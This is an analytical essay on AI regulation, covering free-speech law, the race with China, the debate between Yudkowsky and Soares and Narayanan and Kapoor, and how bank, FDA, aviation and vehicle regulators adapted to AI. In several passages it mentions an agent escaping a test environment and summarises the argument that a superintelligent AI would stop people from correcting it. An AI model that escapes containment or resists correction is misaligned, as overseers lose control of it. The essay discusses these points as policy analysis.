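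In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court considered a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that computer code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting the program because the law behind it targeted what the program did. The same reasoning could support a rule against releasing models that can hack into power stations, but not a rule against models that give offensive opinions.

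A separate question for liability is whether a model's answer is a product or an idea. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people consulted a mushroom encyclopedia, ate wild mushrooms, and needed liver transplants. The court held that the contents of a book were not a product. It distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that faulty software might also count as a product. A chatbot's answer can resemble either the book or the chart, depending on the question.

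None of these cases involved a language model. In 2024 Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked, but did not answer, whether a platform that let a language model decide which posts to remove would still be making an expressive choice of its own. Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death might have produced an answer on chatbots, but the parties settled.

The speech argument is a stronger objection to a power to refuse release than to other components. A duty to guard model weights restricts nobody's expression. Compulsory reporting can usually withstand the argument too, but not always. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, because those parts forced the companies to speak about controversial subjects. By contrast, a report that an agent had escaped from a test would be a statement of fact.

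### Would rules hand the lead to China?

Some people argue that American rules would slow American laboratories while Chinese ones carried on. They say the world would then have the same dangerous systems, but less careful or less friendly people would control the best of them. This claim is about rivalry between countries, so it can be true even if aviation's safety rules fit AI perfectly.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model of a race to build AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and the more safety it has given up, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster that hurts everybody. In the model, extra teams and greater hostility between them can both increase the danger. A team that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster has the most reason to give up safety. If this is roughly right,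 a country that slows down alone may only hand victory to a less careful rival, but all the teams would benefit from a rule that bound them equally. Negotiating such a rule with China would be hard, and verifying compliance would be harder.

A rule's effect on the race depends on what it delays. Developers can keep working on the next model while officials examine the finished one, so a 30-day review delays sales and use more than research. If Sacks was right that Chinese models would catch up in hacking within six months, a month's delay would be a noticeable part of the lead, and a year's delay would exceed it. The limit Amodei proposes on how fast AI may improve itself would affect the race much more directly.

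Chinese companies also have rules to follow. Levy and Perl describe three sets of rules that took effect in 2022 and 2023, which include security assessments for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. These rules show that a country can put requirements on its AI developers and remain competitive. But they are largely about political control, so they aren't evidence that China would accept strict limits on catastrophic risk.

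Some safety rules would help the United States keep a lead in AI. If Chinese laboratories did train their models on millions of Claude's answers, better protection against theft and mass copying would slow them down. In some industries, foreign companies also have to follow American rules. Airbus needs the FAA's approval before American airlines can fly its aircraft, and Congress could treat foreign AI services the same way, though it could not do much about foreign model weights that anyone can download.

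The China argument is therefore a serious objection to long delays and to limits that bind only one country, but a poor one to incident reporting or protecting model weights.

### Stricter rules than other industries, or ordinary ones?

Several of AI's real differences increase the need for protection. If a company can't recall its product, can't fully trust its tests and may cause harm before it sells anything, it seems to need tighter control than a drug company. Amodei expects such control to become necessary when AI systems are more powerful, while others want it now.

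Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) take this view furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training would give a superintelligent AI aims that nobody chose, and that the AI would be able to stop people from correcting it, so engineers would get only one attempt. They compare the task to building space probes, which nobody can repair after launch, and to computer security, where an opponent looks for every flaw. They conclude that no testing regime would be enough and that governments should ban the work worldwide, with international monitoring of even small clusters of advanced chips.

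The ban follows only if the premises about aims and power are right, and neither can be checked by experience before the harm could occur. An agent that broke out of a test environment is some evidence that developers can lose control of a system, but it doesn't come close to showing that they could never regain it. People who find the premises at all plausible may still want strict rules, because the harm from wrongly dismissing them would be permanent.

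Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reply to this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. Factories took roughly 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will also adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which will give people time to adapt their rules.

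They also doubt that anyone can make a model safe in isolation. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing department's request from a fraudster's, so much of the protection has to come from defences such as spam filters. They think keeping powerful models in a few hands would be difficult and would create single points of failure. They prefer making society more resilient to attacks and errors, and they support incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

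The incidents of 2026 count against part of this argument and support another part. Slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because the harm came from a test and no customer had adopted anything. But a misconfigured internet connection is an ordinary mistake with an ordinary remedy, and Hugging Face used its own AI to detect and investigate the attack.

Normal technologies can be heavily regulated, as aircraft and medicines are. Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AI is a normal technology is most persuasive for the many everyday uses of AI, where existing agencies know the dangers, and least persuasive for what happens inside the laboratories that build the most capable models.

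### Verdicts by component

The verdicts below apply to frontier models and to the evidence available in December 2026.

| Component | Differences that affect it most | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse release | Countless uses, catastrophes too rare to count, American speech law | A drug-style judgement of overall benefit and risk does not fit. Refusal over named dangers can work, and the lack of a recall makes it more valuable |
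| Compulsory testing before release | Short product lives, recognisable tests | Fits if tests are quick, partly secret and backed by checks in use |
| Evidence about design | Unexplained workings | Useful, but too incomplete to prove a model safe |
| Containment and security during development | Harm before release, weights that anyone can copy | Needed more than for most products; laboratory rules are a better model than sales rules |
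| Continuous supervision of the firm | None seriously | Fits |
| Incident reporting | Altered copies of published models | Fits, if it also covers incidents during development |
| Recall | Weights that anyone can copy | Works while the developer hosts the model; defeated once the weights are public or stolen |
| Liability and insurance | Catastrophes too large to pay for, unsettled speech law | Fits ordinary harm; weak against catastrophe |

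## What have bank, medical, aviation and road regulators decided about AI?

Banks and the makers of medical devices, aircraft and cars began using AI before any general law covered it, so their regulators, who already had working safety regimes, had to decide which existing rules still worked for AI. Their decisions concern AI used in a bank, a scanner, a cockpit or a car, and don't settle how to regulate the companies that build frontier models.

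### Banks

Banks use mathematical models to set interest rates, detect fraud and estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, which asked banks to manage errors in these models as a risk in their own right. Each model needed sound theory and suitable data. The people validating a model were supposed to be independent of those who built it and have enough authority to get it changed. The bank also had to compare the model's predictions with what happened.

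Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans, or 200, will default. If borrowers default independently, chance alone will rarely move the total by more than about 30. If 300 default, the validators have to find out whether the model is wrong or a recession has hit many borrowers at once.

Much depends on the quality of the checking, as JPMorgan Chase's losses in 2012 showed. Its traders lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives after the bank adopted a new model that made their positions look safer. The bank's own reviewers had approved the model, but a spreadsheet behind it divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result.

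On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the main ideas and is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and most older kinds of AI. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (which carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

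The agencies gave no other reason, and they didn't identify any principle that fails. Elsewhere in the guidance, they address several features that make a chatbot hard to check. They let the timing of validation depend on how often a model changes. They suggest comparing a model with others when the theory behind it is hard to evaluate. They expect a bank to test a supplier's product even if the supplier keeps its code secret.

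Bank regulators could have given a better reason for leaving generative AI out of their guidance. The guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a program that drafts letters produces no estimate for a bank to compare with later losses. But that reason would not justify leaving out a generative system that rates borrowers, because a bank can check the ratings.

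The exclusion of generative AI also changed less than it might seem to, because the agencies will not criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance. Banks must still choose suitable controls for the excluded systems, and regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. But banks lost an agreed description of good practice for those systems. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to ask for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". It isn't clear whether they have published the request.

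The American Banker column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that bankers would have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, warned banks that they were still responsible for the risks. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

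State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, went further in September. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published questions for examiners to ask, documents to request and a way to rank AI systems by risk. The same month, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners already had tools they could use. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said regulators were increasing their scrutiny of AI.

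On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining the kinds of AI that the April guidance had left out. The title comes from a recent executive order, which uses the term for AI in general. The OCC tells examiners to ask how AI adds to familiar risks, such as bad loans and failed operations, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk, and to concentrate on what happens if it goes wrong. A simple program that can start payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

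This is close to asking what a part of a safety regime is for and whether AI changes that. But the OCC's framework creates no new expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Examiners also have less freedom to press their concerns than they used to. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise a bank formally, citing the risks from AI (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

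### Medical software that changes after approval

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that contain AI, according to MedTech Dive. Many of them analyse scans. Retraining a device's AI may improve or worsen its performance, and the company must normally make a new submission to the FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety.

A company can avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and what harm could result. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. After that, the company can release any update that stays within the plan and passes the tests.

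For example, a company might sell software that finds small growths in the lungs, and plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan could require the updated version to find at least 94% of growths in a set of scans it wasn't trained on, without raising more false alarms. If the update finds 93%, the company can't release it. If the company wants the software to find broken ribs as well, it has to go back to the FDA.

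The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). An early one covered software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA still decides before the product goes on sale, but it approves a method of changing the product along with the product itself. This is a good answer to the complaint that AI changes too fast for approval, at least when the company can foresee the changes.

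In October 2025 a petitioner asked the FDA to exempt from pre-sale review certain AI programs that detect disease in scans or move urgent scans to the front of the queue. The petition argued that these programs were similar to products the FDA had already cleared, and that manufacturers could monitor performance after sale. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. It gave reasons specific to these devices: performance varied between them, false results could harm patients, and monitoring after sale had limits.

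### Generative AI in medicine

Change plans are less useful for a device built on another company's language model, since that company may update the model without asking the device maker. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, as an early request for advice on this and other problems with generative AI. The agency says the paper changes no policy, and it leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers.

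The FDA usually expects a software maker to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The agency writes that for generative AI the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

A few thousand chest X-rays can be enough to judge a program, even though no two are identical, because hospitals can supply a fair sample and experts can usually agree on what each one shows. So the number of possible inputs can't be the whole problem. Conversations are harder to sample because what a patient types next depends on what the device has just replied, so old transcripts from other settings may be a poor guide. They are also slow to grade, because two good answers may have hardly a word in common.

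The FDA suggests ranking each function of a device on two scales. One measures how independently the function acts, from giving general information to treating a patient with no human involved. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's examples, some of which fit into a small table:

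| What the device does | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a patient | Cream for a poison ivy rash | Whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts by itself | Antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to firm advice would not lower its rank. Sending every patient to hospital would count as a failure, as would missing an emergency. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the scheme resembles the usual practice in device safety of weighing how likely a harm is against how serious it would be. But Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each position on the scales would require, or how the scales relate to the three existing device classes.

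The FDA drew on the way doctors qualify when it considered how to test devices. Examiners can't test a student on every illness, so they test a selection of skills, and the new doctor then works under supervision. A device would similarly be tested on things such as medical knowledge, dosage calculations, recognising emergencies and resisting attempts to trick it. It would then go through more realistic checks, the least demanding of which uses old patient records. In a "shadow" trial, the device runs in a working clinic but nobody acts on its output. Actors can also play patients, clinicians can judge how the device handles real cases, and the riskiest devices might need a full clinical study.

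Exams are useful for doctors partly because someone who can answer hard questions about the heart can nearly always manage easier tasks that nobody tested. Software may not have that pattern of abilities, so an exam may reveal less about it. The FDA also suggests judging some devices against a "median clinician", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). But clinicians make different mistakes from one another, while a single device may repeat the same mistake with every patient of a certain kind. It could match the median clinician overall and still be dangerous for those patients.

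Lenz doubts that the new vocabulary adds much, since these tests are largely the checks that device makers already carry out. She thinks the FDA skipped the question of how to state precisely what a device should do when its outputs vary. A maker needs that statement before it can set a pass mark.

The FDA would test the finished device, including its safeguards, and would not approve the underlying language model separately, so it would not have to judge a general-purpose product with no list of uses. The model's developer could help device makers by giving the FDA confidential details such as the model's training data, known failures and update plans. MedTech Dive cites a lawyer who compares this to drugs, where a capsule maker can show the FDA a secret recipe without revealing it to the drug company. Sharing these details would be voluntary, and the FDA recognises that model developers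 have little incentive to do so.

The paper's most important question is whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Four months earlier, the agency had told the radiology petitioner that such monitoring had limits. The two positions are consistent if generative AI is much harder to test in advance, but the agency would then be giving more latitude to the less predictable product. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the monitoring options, including repeating the original tests and having clinicians review a sample of real conversations.

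Reviewing a sample works well for common mistakes. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, and clinicians read one conversation in every hundred. On average they will find the first dangerous answer after a million conversations, by which time the device will have given about 100. Monitoring can therefore replace some evidence on ordinary quality, but manufacturers still need to search deliberately for rare, serious errors before release.

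Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through the FDA, strongly supports trading studies before sale for data collected afterwards, because the earlier studies can bankrupt a company with no income yet. Its clients would benefit, but it is right that a study of one version of a device is weak evidence about later ones. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered to rely on later data before, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

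The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two scales but wants clear criteria for placing a device on them. It worries that a small change in how a device is described could greatly change the rules it faces, so companies would design their products around the boundaries. It also rejects the idea of general "competency" and asks for tests of specific tasks. Such tests are a fair response to the weakness in the comparison with doctors, and they would probably make testing cheaper.

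Groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to answer for the safety of the generative AI medical devices they make, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Doctors have an obvious interest in not being blamed, but they also usually can't inspect the model. An older disagreement about FDA regulation also remains. After a 2024 hearing, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated procedures (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

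### Aircraft

Makers of airliners usually show that their software is safe by following a standard called DO-178C. Engineers write down what the software must do and break this into detailed requirements. They then trace every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to a test. For the most critical software, the tests must also exercise each decision in the code and show that every condition in that decision can affect its result.

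Neither method works for a neural network. Engineers can require a network to find the runway in a camera image, but they can't break that down into a requirement for each of its millions of weights, because the weights come from training examples. Testing every line of code is easy but nearly worthless, because the code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, and a few pictures may run all of it whether or not the network can recognise a runway.

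The difference therefore stops a known part of the procedure from working, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on a substitute. In 2020 EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing a camera system for landing, published a study proposing "learning assurance", which treats the training data as part of the design. Engineers first define the conditions in which the system will operate, such as the light, the weather, the angle of approach and the types of runway. They show that the data cover those conditions, and set some of the data aside. After training, they test the network on this unseen data, and again once it runs on the aircraft's own computer.

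EASA developed these ideas in guidance in 2024 and published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. It began with systems that help a pilot or work alongside one, and left more independent ones for later. Its guidance assumes that a system stops learning before it enters service, so the network in the aircraft is the one that engineers tested, and the next version needs new evidence.

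The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in use. It calls for an incremental approach that starts where the risk is low. It also advises against treating AI like a person, because a tool has no responsibility of its own and people must remain answerable for it. This principle is in some tension with the FDA's comparison between devices and doctors, though the FDA borrows only the methods of examination and would still hold a company responsible.

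Learning assurance can't show by itself that a network meets aviation's strictest limits on failure. Engineers can reduce how much it has to show by adding a simple monitor, built and tested with traditional methods. For example, the monitor could reject the camera's estimate of the runway's position if it disagrees with the satellite navigation. If the monitor misses only one wrong estimate in a million, the pair will meet the one-in-a-billion limit even if the network is wrong once in 1,000 landings. About 3,000 representative landings without an error would support that rate for the network. The monitor needs its own source of information, and there may be none for a camera that looks for small drones in the aircraft's path.

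### Cars without a steering wheel

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and regulators don't approve cars before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and orders recalls. The standards mostly cover equipment, while the states decide who may drive. A driverless car with ordinary controls can therefore meet every federal standard, as the Jaguars in Waymo's taxi service do.

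The difficulty comes when a company removes the controls. Google asked NHTSA about this, and the agency replied in February 2016 that it was willing to treat the self-driving system as the "driver" in its rules. But the brake standard required a foot-operated control, and treating the software as the driver did not satisfy that requirement. Google would need an exemption or a new rule.

The law lets NHTSA exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer from safety standards each year. In February 2020 it granted the first exemption for a driverless vehicle to Nuro, for a small delivery vehicle that carried no people and travelled at no more than 25 miles an hour. Nuro could omit the mirrors and windscreen, which had no purpose with nobody inside, and a softer front might even be safer for pedestrians. The legal ground for the exemption was that the vehicle was electric, and had little to do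 with automation. The law allows exemptions that help develop low-emission vehicles as long as they don't unreasonably reduce safety. That test is weaker than the one in aviation, which requires an equivalent level of safety.

In March 2022 NHTSA rewrote its crash protection standards to account for vehicles without manual controls. It kept the purpose of each standard but changed wording that referred to the driver's seat and the steering wheel. A person sitting where the driver would have sat now gets the same protection as a front passenger, and vehicles that carry only goods are exempt from rules that protect people inside.

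Zoox, which Amazon owns, was more aggressive. In 2022 it certified that its taxi met the standards even though the vehicle had no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an inquiry. In August 2025 the agency closed the inquiry and exempted Zoox for demonstration rides, under a programme that had previously covered only imported vehicles. Zoox agreed to stop claiming that its vehicles complied. The following month NHTSA announced plans to rewrite further standards, including those on gear controls, windscreen wipers and lights.

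Most of these requirements are easy to drop for driverless vehicles, since software doesn't look through a windscreen. But they helped human drivers see, and the federal standards don't test whether a driverless system detects its surroundings well enough. The standards didn't need such a test when states examined human drivers. Removing mirrors without testing what replaces them leaves part of the old protection to state permits and the company's own checks.

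The European Union and Britain have rules on how automated vehicles drive. Since 2022 the European Union has had a procedure for approving fully automated vehicles before sale, at first in limited numbers. Authorities examine how the company manages safety, test the vehicle in various situations and require reports on how it performs on the road. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes driving by people who are drunk or tired.

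### Leaving AI out or changing the rule

The OCC has drawn opposite conclusions from the fact that generative AI is new and changing quickly. In April 2026 it gave this as a reason to leave the technology out of its guidance for banks. In November it described the technology in almost the same words, but concluded that examiners needed a framework that the agency would update regularly. The second conclusion is better, because rapid change is a reason to revise guidance often and doesn't justify giving banks none.

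The FDA, EASA and NHTSA gave more specific reasons for departing from old methods. They named a test that would not work or a part that no longer had a use, so critics could argue about the replacement. Adapting rules this way is slow, and six years passed between NHTSA's letter to Google and the new crash standards. Until an agency finishes adapting a rule, the old one usually delays a product, which can lead to deaths if the product is safer than what people use now. Exempting AI from the rule avoids that delay but gives customers less protection in the meantime.

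Cars provide the best evidence on results. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, though the second figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo has an interest in the outcome, but American rules require it to report crashes, so outsiders can check much of the data. American traffic kills about one person per 80 million miles, so the study covers too few miles to show whether the cars prevent deaths. Waymo's cars also had steering wheels and met the ordinary standards, so their record is evidence about the software but doesn't show whether exemptions from those standards are safe.

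The reporting rule faced a harder test in October 2023, when a car knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software and later paid a $1.5 million penalty. Incident reporting and recall both worked on AI, but only after officials learned what Cruise had left out.

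For medical AI, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues examined 950 devices in 2025. Manufacturers had recalled 60, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical testing were more likely to be recalled. This supports the FDA's refusal to drop review before sale, although it may also mean that the existing review is too lenient. These findings do not cover generative AI. The government told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative device. Innolitics cites one from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, but it uses a language model only for the conversation, and its medical decisions follow a fixed protocol.

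Aviation has little experience of machine learning in the systems that keep an aircraft flying, because its regulators chose to start with less critical ones. Banks have moved faster and already use generative AI in their daily work. They don't have to publish how often these systems make mistakes, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving generative AI out of the guidance did any harm.
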